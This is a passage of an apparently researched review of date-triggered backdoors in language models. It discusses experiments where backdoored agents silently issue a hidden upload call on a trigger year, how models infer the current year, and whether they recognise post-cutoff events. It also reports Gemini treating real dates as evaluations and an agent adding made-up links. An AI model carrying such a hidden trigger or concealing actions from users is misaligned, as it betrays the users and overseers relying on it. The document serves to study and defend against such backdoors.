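| Backdoored (6 models) | 88–90% | 99.6–99.9% | 0–0.6% |

The middle row is the most useful part of the design, and *Sleeper Cell* had no equivalent. The two models in that row were trained the same way apart from the backdoored half of the data, and they never produced the hidden call, so the call must come from that half. The table also shows that the backdoored model does its advertised job far better than the model it came from, which is a reason someone might install it.

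False activation rose with temperature, to between 2 and 4 percent at the highest setting, and testers could look for these false activations. The March results showed the opposite pattern. The reason is unclear, but a couple of awkward requests among 89 would be enough to explain it.

At temperature 0, none of the replies in 2026 mentioned the hidden call. In 95 to 97 percent of the cases where the backdoored models fired, they issued it alongside the call the user had requested. When the researchers placed the same hidden call and its result in the context of an unmodified model, more than 90 percent of its replies mentioned the upload. The Morgin backdoor is much easier to notice, because the user asks a question and gets no answer. This difference is important for a trigger meant to set off many copies, because if the copies that act on Friday go unnoticed, nobody will warn the people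 who open theirs on Monday.

### The same training with different results

These figures all describe models that had learned the backdoor, but not every attempt succeeds. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with varying amounts of data. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 percent of triggered requests, which happened in 63 runs. Many of the other runs deliberately used too little data, so 63 in 161 does not estimate an attacker's chance of success.

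Four training runs used identical data and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. The resulting models scored almost the same on the usual measure of training progress, but the rate at which their backdoors fired on triggered requests ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

A model can also learn the hidden behaviour well but the date condition poorly, so that the backdoor fires on dates it shouldn't. In 25 of the 63 models with an installed backdoor, the backdoor fired on more than 2 percent of the requests dated before 2026, and in some of those models on more than 10 percent.

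An attacker can get around both problems by training several models and releasing the best one. The problems matter more for interpreting the Morgin result, which comes from a single adapter. That adapter fired on 9 of 10 new prompts, which shows that such training can work on a model of that size. A single adapter gives little evidence of how often the training works, or how consistently a second adapter would fire only on September 1.

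### Years that the training never paired with the behaviour

In the Morgin and Armada experiments, the training data paired the date with the hidden behaviour. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes a model whose behaviour changes when a particular year is stated, although its training data never paired that year with the behaviour. Searching the data for the trigger year would therefore find no example of the behaviour alongside it.

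A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), shows that a trigger can be only loosely related to the training data, though none of the triggers it lists is a date. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained poison. The model then answered general questions normally and gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck. It gave harmful answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The training data had contained no career advice and no fishing trips.

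Other cues were more effective. Some of the models were trained on a mixture of ordinary chat and insecure code. Without a cue, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for every answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent, and for GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, it was 43 percent. In other experiments, the training data included a system prompt that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues could then bring out the behaviour with similar system prompts, including some with the opposite meaning.

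If dates work in the same way, a model might react to dates that resemble the intended one, or to a sentence stating that the date has not arrived. This is an extrapolation from results on fish and Python, so it would need to be tested with dates.

A date trigger could also arise by accident. Chat templates often write the date into the input, so if a developer generated a faulty batch of training data in one month, every example in it might carry that month's date. A model could then learn to associate the date with the faults. This would mainly affect software that still inserts an old default date, because a prompt that takes its date from a correct clock would never contain the past date again.

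Even with the Python prompt, more than half of the answers were harmless, whereas the year trigger in *SilentCall* worked more than 99 percent of the time. Behaviour that a model picks up indirectly might still harm many users, but it is a poor way to make thousands of copies act in the same hour.

### What nine out of ten can support

Ten prompts are enough to show that the date matters. If the Morgin model created its odd file 5 percent of the time regardless of the date, which is a high estimate for such an unusual action, the probability of seeing it at least nine times in ten would be less than one in 50 billion.

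They are far too few to show how often the backdoor fires. If *p* is the probability that it fires on a new prompt, a 95 percent confidence interval contains the values of *p* that fit reasonably well with a result of 9 in 10. The standard exact method finds the lower end, *p<sub>L</sub>*, as the value at which nine or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5 percent. The upper end, *p<sub>U</sub>*, is the value at which nine or fewer would have that probability:

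$$
10\,p_L^{9}(1-p_L) + p_L^{10} = 0.025
\qquad
1 - p_U^{10} = 0.025
$$

The solutions are about 0.55 and 0.997. The true rate could be slightly better than a coin toss, or the backdoor could be almost certain to fire. The same method gives these intervals for the other experiments:

| Test | Parameters | Fired with the trigger | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgin, familiar prompts | 2 billion | 7 of 8 | 47–99.7% |
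| Morgin, new prompts | 2 billion | 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, *Sleeper Cell*, temperature 0 | 4 billion | 89 of 89 | 96–100% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, *SilentCall*, least reliable model | 4 billion | 996 of 1,000 | 99.0–99.9% |

The Morgin interval is wide enough to affect how many agents act at the same time. If software gives the date to 800 of 1,000 agents, between about 440 and 800 would act on their first request. This range narrows as the agents keep working. At a rate of 55 percent per request, an agent has a 98 percent chance of acting within five requests, if the requests are independent. Measuring a rate of 90 percent to within five percentage points would take about 140 prompts.

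The evidence on false activation is even weaker for backdoors meant to stay dormant for a long time. A backdoor that stays inactive for ten prompts in a row could still have a false activation rate as high as 31 percent. The best model in *SilentCall* never activated in 1,000 requests with earlier years, but the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.37 percent. At that rate, copies handling a million conversations a day would misfire 3,700 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 requests are too few to show that.

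These intervals also account only for chance in sampling requests of the same kind. The prompts in the Morgin test are not a random sample of what people ask a coding agent, and the Armada requests are synthetic programming tasks. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that such data may lack the ambiguity and odd cases of real use. They also leave long tasks with many tool calls, where an agent does most of its damage, to later work. In those tasks, the date line may be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the agent does something important.

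### Dates as fixed phrases

OpenCode writes the date in the same format every time, so every prompt on September 1, 2026 contains the same string. The Morgin model could have scored 9 out of 10 by learning that string as a secret phrase, without understanding it as a date. Neighbouring dates would not have triggered it, because they are different strings. Similarly, the models in both Armada papers could have learned to look for the four digits 2026. The triggered and untriggered prompts differed only in the year, so the models would have scored the same whether they looked for those digits or understood the date.

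One could separate the two explanations by writing the date in words, changing the year to 2027, or putting the digits 2026 in a file name while the system prompt gives the year as 2024. A model that had learned a phrase would not react to the date in words or to 2027, but might react to the file name.

An attacker whose victims all use the same harness doesn't need to care which it is. But the rates above 99 percent probably overstate how often a date trigger would work where the wording of the date varies.

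The Morgin and Armada models all come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the largest has only eight billion parameters. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that using one model family, one trigger and one hidden behaviour is a limitation. They also suggest that a region, an account or a topic could replace the date, since their training method does not depend on the trigger being a date. That is plausible, given the triggers in other experiments, but they did not test it.

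No one outside these groups has checked the numbers. The people who trained each model also chose the prompts and scored the responses. That is normal for a first demonstration, and there is no sign of misreporting, but it leaves room for choices that make the results look better, such as stopping at the adapter that worked. The Armada team did not release the *Sleeper Cell* models. It offers the *SilentCall* models to verified researchers on request, so another group could test them with differently written dates, longer tasks and the year 2027.

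## What year a model takes it to be

The models that Morgin and Armada trained got their date from a system prompt. Many copies of a model run without a date in the prompt, but their weights still lead them to treat some year as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured that year from a model's grammar and from its answer to a direct question. The two results usually agree after fine-tuning, but few things that change one also change the other.

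### The year in the grammar

When a language model continues the words "In 1960 there", the most probable next word is "was". After "In 2045 there", it is a word like "will". Somewhere between these years the preference flips, and the flip marks the present as far as the model's grammar is concerned. This is the associative current year:

$$
\text{associative current year} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}
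$$

Here *p<sub>y</sub>*(past) is the combined probability of "was" and "were" after "In *y* there", and *p<sub>y</sub>*(present or future) is the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will". Present and future share one term because English uses the present tense for both, as in "In 2028 there is an election". The five words account for more than 90 percent of the probability on average, so ignoring other words changes little.

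The test worked well on 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. On average, the associative year was off from the training cutoff by about ten months. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years too early in eight, and was a year too late in one. An older method, which looks for the month whose documents a model predicts best, was off by 2.7 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, although the estimate for one model was then January 2029, five years after its data ended.

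The verb forms a model learns to use with a year depend on when people wrote its training text. Someone writing in 2015 uses the future tense for 2018, and someone writing in 2022 uses the past tense. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count which verb forms follow "In [year] there". The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and 2024 for the second, which used a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Between the two stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion-parameter model. Later fine-tuning barely changed it.

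### The year in a direct answer

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, including "As of today, what is the year?" and a request for a story that starts with the current year. They averaged the ten answers and rounded to a whole year.

Before fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter OLMo2's answers for the current year averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, which was the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

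Two retraining experiments show what caused the change. In the first, the researchers removed every training example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data. The model then gave 2021 on nine of the ten prompts and no year on the other, so learning to follow instructions made its answers consistent but did not move them to 2023. In the second, they shifted every four-digit number in the data by a fixed amount, and the answer shifted with them. When they added 200, the model gave the year as 2223.

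Whoever fine-tunes a model therefore determines which year it gives, usually without meaning to. If two companies fine-tune the same open model on data from different years, their copies should give different years whenever the context doesn't make the year clear.

### Changing one year and not the other

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move the small OLMo2 model to a different year. For each year from 1900 to 2250, they put a sentence such as "The current year is 2058" in the system prompt. For eight target years, they also tried both retraining on shifted data and weight editing, which changes the weights in a few chosen layers to replace a stored association with a new one. The table shows how often each method moved the model to exactly the target year.

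| Method | Direct question | Tense test |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 50.7% of 351 | 1.4% of 351 |
| Year in the system prompt, after fine-tuning with such prompts | 94.6% of 351 | 1.7% of 351 |
| Retraining on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Editing the answer to the direct question | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Editing the link between years and tenses | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The 94.6 percent depends on the fine-tuning. Without it, the same model missed the stated year by almost seven years on average.

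Even the 1.7 percent figure overstates the effect of prompting on the tense test. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so all six matches must come from target years in that range, where the model's use of tense had to change little or not at all.

Retraining moved the year implied by the model's verb tenses forward but not back. For the targets 2029, 2041 and 2058, the tense test gave 2029, 2040 and 2050. It gave 2020 for all four targets between 1988 and 2017, and 2022 for the target 2223. Editing the link between years and tenses brought the test result within six years of all eight targets, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked the year directly.

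Nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families give a less tidy picture. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried only prompting on these:

| Model | Direct question matches stated year | Tense test matches stated year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
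| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Gemma 3 27B follows the stated year far less often than the 12B model. The scoring may exaggerate some gaps, because a single reply out of ten that ignores the prompt can move the average away from the target.

The last row also weakens the claim that a prompt cannot change a model's grammar, because a prompt did so for more than half of the years in the largest Qwen model. Commercial models are much larger than any of these, and nobody has published the same test on them.

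The Morgin experiment used Qwen 3.5 2B, which gave the year in its prompt only about a third of the time. The backdoored version still reacted to the trigger date on 9 of 10 new prompts, so training can evidently attach a hidden behaviour to a date even in a model that uses dates poorly in its ordinary answers.

### Evidence for two mechanisms

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the two years inside the seven-billion-parameter OLMo2. For the tense test, they found a single direction in the model's internal signals, at the last token of the year, that controls the choice of tense. When they copied the signal along this direction from a prompt with a past year into one with a future year, the verb changed to the past tense. Copying along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14 percent of cases, the share of pairs where the tense wasn't supposed to change anyway.

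In the early layers, the same direction also worked for numbers that were not years, such as 1789 in a sum. Only later layers distinguished years from other four-digit numbers. A trigger that relied on the early signal might therefore respond to an invoice for 2031 euros. Nobody has tested this on a backdoored model.

The researchers switched off small parts of the network and recorded which ones changed the answer to the direct question. The important parts differed from one wording to the next, and the researchers found no location that all the wordings shared. Often the first token of the prompt mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time.

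Failing to find a common mechanism is weaker evidence than finding one, and this search covered one model. The editing results are more convincing because each edit changed the year it targeted and barely affected the other, but they come from an even smaller model and only eight target years.

A line in the system prompt can easily change the declarative year, and it can also change the behaviour of a date-triggered backdoor that responds to that line. The associative year mostly stays near the end of the training data, so a backdoor that depended on it alone would behave the same way in 2026 and 2031.

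### Ages, office-holders and version numbers

Text can reveal the year without stating it. An email that congratulates a woman born in 1996 on her 35th birthday comes from 2031, and a model can work this out without knowing about anything after its training cutoff. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) does the same with photographs, adding each person's estimated age to their known birth year and combining the results for everyone it can identify. If the estimated age of one face is four years too high, the year is four years too late, but errors over several faces partly cancel.

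Office-holders and products are harder to use, because a model has to know when the person took office or the product came out. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the OLMo2 models 29 phrases that named an event without its year, such as "During the Paris climate talks, there". If the models had connected each event with its date, they should have used more present and future verbs for events near or after the cutoff. They used mostly the past tense throughout, even for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles.

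A second test asked for the latest holder of each of 18 titles, including the British prime minister and the host of the Winter Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff on 4 percent of prompts and an outdated one on 81 percent. Fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54 percent of the time, and 25 percent of their responses were current. *Set the Clock* (2024) had reported a similar lag in Meta's Llama 2, whose training data ran to 2022 but whose answers mostly fitted the world of about 2019.

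Larger models are better at dating things, but partly from memory. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash dated 58 percent of the best-known buildings to within five years from a photograph, but only 24 percent of the least-known. A building's popularity on Wikipedia shouldn't make its architecture easier to date, so much of the higher score is probably recall. Other tests also use past dates. *A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) tested how well 37 models could date more than 10,000 images, and one task in *Time-R1* (2025) is to work out the month of an event from a news headline and summary. A model cannot recall what happened after its training cutoff, so results like these probably overstate how well it could work out the present date.

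Opper's *what year is it ?* (2026) is an informal record of ten models' answers when asked the year in March 2026. Five answered 2024, two answered 2025 and three answered 2026. The average error was 1.2 years, and every wrong answer was too early. At least one of the three correct models had the date in its context.

Opper's *What year is it today?* (2026) records six models' answers to that question in May. GPT-5.5 answered 2026, citing a date in its context, and Ministral 3 8B changed its answer from 2024 to 2026 after reading the other replies. Two models answered 2024, and one declined to name a year. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 2025, although it placed its training data in 2025 and noted that models usually stay in use for a year or more after their cutoff, which together imply 2026. Each model answered only once or twice, and their prompts differed, so these answers cannot be used to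 estimate error rates.

Sometimes a model doesn't relate a question to the present at all. The post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* put that question to GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system prompt, and the model almost always answered yes. People would take the question to mean last December. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on December 7 were Nazis, the model always answered yes, but it did so only 20 percent of the time for December 12. December 7 is the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the model probably inferred the year 1941 from the date alone.

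Models use many more clues when a prompt tells them to look. In May 2026 the blogger sphelps, in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, asked several models what they could infer from the conversation alone about the world after their cutoff. Claude Opus 4.7 inferred from the digits 20251001 in another model's identifier that the other model was released around October 1, 2025. In a coding harness, the same model took version 7.0 of the Linux kernel as a sign that time had passed. The web versions already had the date in their prompts, so the exercise couldn't measure how accurately they would have estimated it. Agents also look for such clues without being told to. In *AgentTime* (2026), many agents that had to estimate how long their work had taken searched their own logs for clock readings.

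A model may find evidence of the current date and still reject it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) collects passages from Gemini 3.0 Pro's written reasoning in February 2026. The model treated search results about a second Trump administration as satire or an alternate reality, and the newly released GPT-5.2 as a speculative model. It took the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as a sign that somebody was testing it. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried Gemini 3 without internet access in November 2025. It did not accept that the year was 2025 until it could search the web, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025).

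It isn't clear how such doubts would affect a backdoor. A backdoor triggered by the digits in a date line could fire even if the model's reasoning treated the date as part of a test, but one that required the model to treat the date as real might not.

### An estimate from the cutoff, the delay and the period of use

Suppose that a model has no clues at all. It could still reason that developers release a model some time after its data end and then keep it in service for a while. If *K* is the training cutoff, *L* the delay before release and *U* the period of use, and if people use the model equally on every day of that period, the best single guess for today is the middle of the period:

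$$
\hat{t} = K + L + \frac{U}{2}
$$

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's cutoff as January 2026 and its release date as June 9, 2026, and says that the company will not retire it before June 9, 2027. Counting from the end of January, *L* is 129 days. If the model is in use for exactly a year, the midpoint is December 8, 2026, about ten months after the cutoff. A randomly chosen day of that year has a 56 percent chance (206/365) of falling in 2026 and a 44 percent chance of falling in 2027.

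Fable 5 could not have had these release and retirement dates in its training data. It would have to estimate them from older models, whose timelines vary a lot. By the dates in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, a consultant's compilation, the delay between cutoff and release was under five months for GPT-5.5 and about 16 months for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a 16-month delay, the same calculation would give the end of November 2027. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates, so a model that relied on older examples would tend to guess too late.

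The cutoff is uncertain too. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoffs developers published with those in the models' own answers. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was April 2024, nine months before the date Anthropic gives. A mistake of that size would move the estimate for Fable 5 to March 2026, three months before anyone could buy it. Some models come much closer, such as Cohere's Command A, which was only a month early.

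A model's period of use is easier to check after the model is retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the company's API on November 30, 2026. Its identifier includes the date September 29, 2025, so it was available for 14 months. Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. A copy that assumed the current date was its training cutoff would have been two months behind on its first day and 16 months behind on its last. With the true delay and period of use, the formula gives April 30, 2026, which is within seven months of any date in that period.

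Assuming equal use on every day is also a simplification. Anthropic already lists Fable 5 as a legacy model, with two successors on sale. If most customers have stopped using it, a typical request came earlier than the middle of the period. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model have no retirement date, so the possible dates for a request extend much further into the future.

### The same estimate every day

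However good the estimate is, it doesn't change as time passes. Suppose Fable 5 had a backdoor meant to act from January 1, 2027 onwards, and a copy without any date in its context could calculate the 44 percent exactly. It would get the same result on December 31, 2026 and on January 1, 2027. If the backdoor acted on any probability above 40 percent, it would have acted since the day of release, and if it required 50 percent, it would never act. If it acted at random in 44 percent of conversations, it would do so at the same rate before and after the date.

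A model can detect that the trigger date has arrived only from new text in its context, such as a date line or news that it recognises as later than its training. Ordinary clues can also move its estimate of the current date, but only in steps.

For example, suppose a program releases a numbered version every two months, the latest version in Fable 5's training data is version 40, from January 2026, and a log file shows version 45. Five more versions take ten months, so today is no earlier than November 2026. This rules out 145 of the 365 possible days and raises the probability that 2027 has begun from 44 to 72 percent. A file dated February 2027 would raise it to nearly 100 percent, so a model can use such clues to infer the year even when an operator hides the date line.

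Copies that read different files would reach a given level of confidence about the date weeks or months apart, and some would never reach it. A backdoor that relied on inferring the date from files could still do damage, but the copies would be far less likely to act on the same day than if they received a date line.

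## Whether a model can tell that an event came after its training

A post-cutoff trigger depends on the model recognising news as new. Suppose that an email mentions a strike at a port in Chile, and that nothing in the model's training covered it. To treat the strike as recent, the model needs three abilities:

- It needs a usable estimate of when its training data end.
- It needs to register that the strike is unfamiliar.
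- It needs to work out that the strike is unfamiliar because it happened later.

The hardest step is inferring that an unfamiliar event happened after training. If an email mentions a strike at a Chilean port that the model doesn't recognize, the strike may have happened in 2019 and been reported only in the local paper, or the sender may have invented it. If the email includes a date, the model can skip this step and compare the date with its training cutoff, even if it knows nothing about Chilean ports.

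### Ten articles from CNN

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) includes a pilot experiment added after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They gave GPT-4 the first three paragraphs of ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and the rest from 2023, and asked whether each text could be part of its pretraining data. GPT-4 answered all ten correctly, citing its September 2021 data cutoff and reasoning from it. Random guessing would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average.

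The researchers then removed all information about dates. This time six answers were right, three were ambiguous and one was wrong. The model now relied on contradictions between the article and its training data. For example, one answer cited a person whose job in the article differed from the one they had held before the cutoff. Such a contradiction suggests that something has changed, so it is better evidence than an unfamiliar event, such as a port strike, that contradicts nothing in the training data.

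Six correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. None of the articles came from the eight months before the cutoff or the fifteen months after it, so the pilot did not test how the model handles events close to the cutoff. The articles came from CNN, which mostly covers events that many other outlets also cover, so the pilot left out obscure events.

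Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have put the training cutoff in a hidden prompt or the fine-tuning data. They also asked the model directly whether events came after its training. A backdoored agent would have to make this distinction without being asked, while doing another task, although its creator could train it to do so.

### Three dates for one cutoff

*LLMLagBench* also measured where models' knowledge ends. Its authors, at the University of Lodz, put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to each model, and scored every answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the scores dropped suddenly. These are some of the results, for models from 2024 and 2025:

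| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops | "Don't know" or evasive after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
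| gpt-oss 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Of the 23 models in the study whose developers had published a training cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date when asked, six gave the same month, and none gave a later one. A model that relied on too early a date would treat some events covered by its training data as new. For gpt-oss 120B, this would apply to about two years of events.

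Many models' scores drop twice as the events they are tested on get more recent. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Anthropic may have finished the main pretraining in early 2023 and then added selected newer text, but only Anthropic could confirm this.

A model's knowledge cutoff also differs by subject. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes *Dated Data*, a 2024 paper for which a team led by Jeffrey Cheng measured the probability a model gave to successive versions of the same documents. The effective cutoff for a subject is the point at which that probability starts to fall, and it was often much earlier than the model's stated cutoff. One cause is that a fresh copy of the web still contains many old pages. Another is that developers delete near-duplicates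 from their training data, and the version they keep may be an old one. A model may then have information about a football club only up to 2021 and about a government up to 2023, so a report on the club's 2022 season would look new to it.

Paleka and colleagues found that a model's knowledge could also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. They note that the developer's cutoff may refer only to pretraining, while the examples of preferred answers used in later training are newer.

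Even a deliberate training cutoff does not sharply separate earlier events from later ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to test models trained only on old text. The models' surprisal, which is higher for text they rate as less likely, began to rise close to the cutoff, on both sides of it, and settled at a higher level afterwards.

### Other reasons an event looks unfamiliar

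How much a model knows about events before its cutoff depends heavily on where they happened. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on notable events in 22 countries, using Wikipedia's yearly summaries and the news articles they cite. For events before 2023, which all nine models' training data should cover, accuracy for nine of the countries was at least 20 percentage points below that for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. A backdoor triggered by unfamiliar events would probably misfire more often for users in Kinshasa than for users in Chicago.

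The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 give a rough idea of how weak the inference from "unfamiliar" to "later" is. The model declined or evaded 95.1 percent of the questions about events after December 2024, but also 46.8 percent of those about events in the 22 months before. If *s* is the share of later events among all those an agent reads about, and every other event comes from those 22 months, the probability that an unfamiliar event is a later one is

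$$
P(\text{later} \mid \text{unfamiliar}) = \frac{0.951\,s}{0.951\,s + 0.468\,(1-s)}
$$

If half the events came after training, this is 67 percent. If one in ten did, as might be true for an agent that sorts a company's archive, it is 18 percent. The calculation treats every refusal as a sign that the model is unfamiliar with the event, but the questions ask for details such as an exact date, and a model may know of an event without knowing the detail.

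A model may also decline to answer because its training taught it to. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that Tülu 3, an open model, refused questions about the iPhone 13, which Apple released in 2021, although the underlying model's training data run to December 2023. The fine-tuning data contained several examples of refusing to give technical details of the phone, apparently to teach the model to protect confidential information. The model instead learned to refuse anything about the iPhone 13.

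Asking the model directly also has problems. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, whose training cutoff is October 2023, about 20 topics and events. The model placed eight after its cutoff. Four are specific events that did come later, such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. But the eight also include "Worldwide Protests and Civil Unrest" and a heading for murder and other violent crime, which belong to no particular year.

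The same study shows how an event after training can seem familiar to a model. The researchers asked whether the model had any basis for judging individual false claims about each event. For the Olympics and the bridge, it reported no basis for more than half of the claims. For the World Economic Forum's 2024 meeting in Davos, the figure was only 17 percent, because conspiracy theories about the forum are much older than the meeting.

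Surprise measured inside the network is also an unclear signal that an event came after training. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese, trained on text up to 1840, with histories that describe events year by year. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was about 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820. General-purpose models showed no such rise. But other models trained on old text showed a rise of 9 percent or more, whether or not their data ended in 1840, and one had been trained on the history used in the test. Some of the surprise therefore comes from something other than the events being later than the training data, perhaps the way the later passages are written.

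A backdoor could also learn to respond to the style of news headlines rather than to whether an event came after training. For a backdoor triggered by headlines, *ContextBench* scored attempts to reconstruct the trigger partly on style, such as clipped wording, which headlines from 1995 also have.

### New events and invented ones

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, November 2026) tests whether current models can distinguish genuine recent news from invented news. The researchers built 195 sets of five passages, each with one invented article and four passages of genuine news from 2026. Each model saw one passage at a time, together with the date, and had to judge whether it was fabricated. Before the test, the researchers asked the models about 20 dated events from 2026, and they answered "unknown" every time.

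| Model | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

Overall, the models labeled 98 percent of the invented passages as fabricated, but also 46 percent of the genuine news passages. Since there were four genuine passages for every invented one, about two-thirds of the passages they called fabricated were real. The models made this mistake even when they had the correct date.

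The models did have some information about which passage was false. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five was invented, they picked the right one 94 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They could rank the passages by plausibility, but they set a poor threshold for calling one fabricated. Training can move that threshold, and someone planting a backdoor would be training the model anyway.

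The task a model is given also matters a great deal. In the main experiment, models used the same kinds of articles to forecast share prices. When a system that searched once had the invented article in its context, it gave the article's event as the reason for 95 percent of its forecasts and questioned whether the event was real in only 6 percent of its explanations. A model may therefore call an article fake when asked to check it and still act on it when asked to do something else.

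The models in this test did not have to say whether each event came before or after the cutoff, so the test does not measure how accurately they can tell. Its false alarms are a different kind of mistake, in which a model rejects a true report of something new.

### True news taken for fiction

The best-known case is Andrej Karpathy's session with an offline Gemini 3 the day before its release. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and it accused Karpathy of trying to trick it about the date, according to Digital Watch. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model as saying it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

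Being offline was not the only reason Gemini 3 misjudged the date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post from about the same time, describes its author asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its written reasoning, the model placed that date in the future, doubted that GPT-5 existed and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It then edited the text as requested.

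Gemini still did this in 2026. In the February reasoning collected in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model also tried to explain the date by considering that the system clock might be wrong or that it was being asked for predictions. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that the agent had added made-up links to his website and attributed them to its assumption about the year. The Gemini website gave him current, working links on the same subject.

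Other companies' products have made similar mistakes. On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered that the capture had not happened. Perplexity attributed such claims to misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events", according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

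Wired attributed ChatGPT's answer to its training cutoff of September 2024. Researchers at the Tow Center object in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* that the cutoff would have made every answer out of date, and not all of the answers they collected were. Whether the software ran a web search probably mattered as much as what the model knew.

These are anecdotes, and people share the funniest ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often models disbelieve events from after their training. They do show that the judgement has two parts. In the Gemini cases, the model correctly noticed that the text described a time after its data ended, but wrongly concluded from this that the text was not about the real world.

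### Firing early and staying silent

A backdoor triggered by post-cutoff events can activate from the day the model is released, so "early" here means activating on text from before the cutoff, including the older text a developer uses in tests. The mistakes that cause this depend on what the backdoor has learned to react to.

| What the backdoor reacts to | What makes it fire early | What keeps it silent |
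|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | Obscure or local events from before the cutoff, and invented ones | New events that resemble old ones, or that entered the later training data |
| Dates after the model's estimate of its cutoff | An estimate that is too early | Text without dates |
| New events that the model accepts as real | Convincing inventions | True news taken for fiction or a test |

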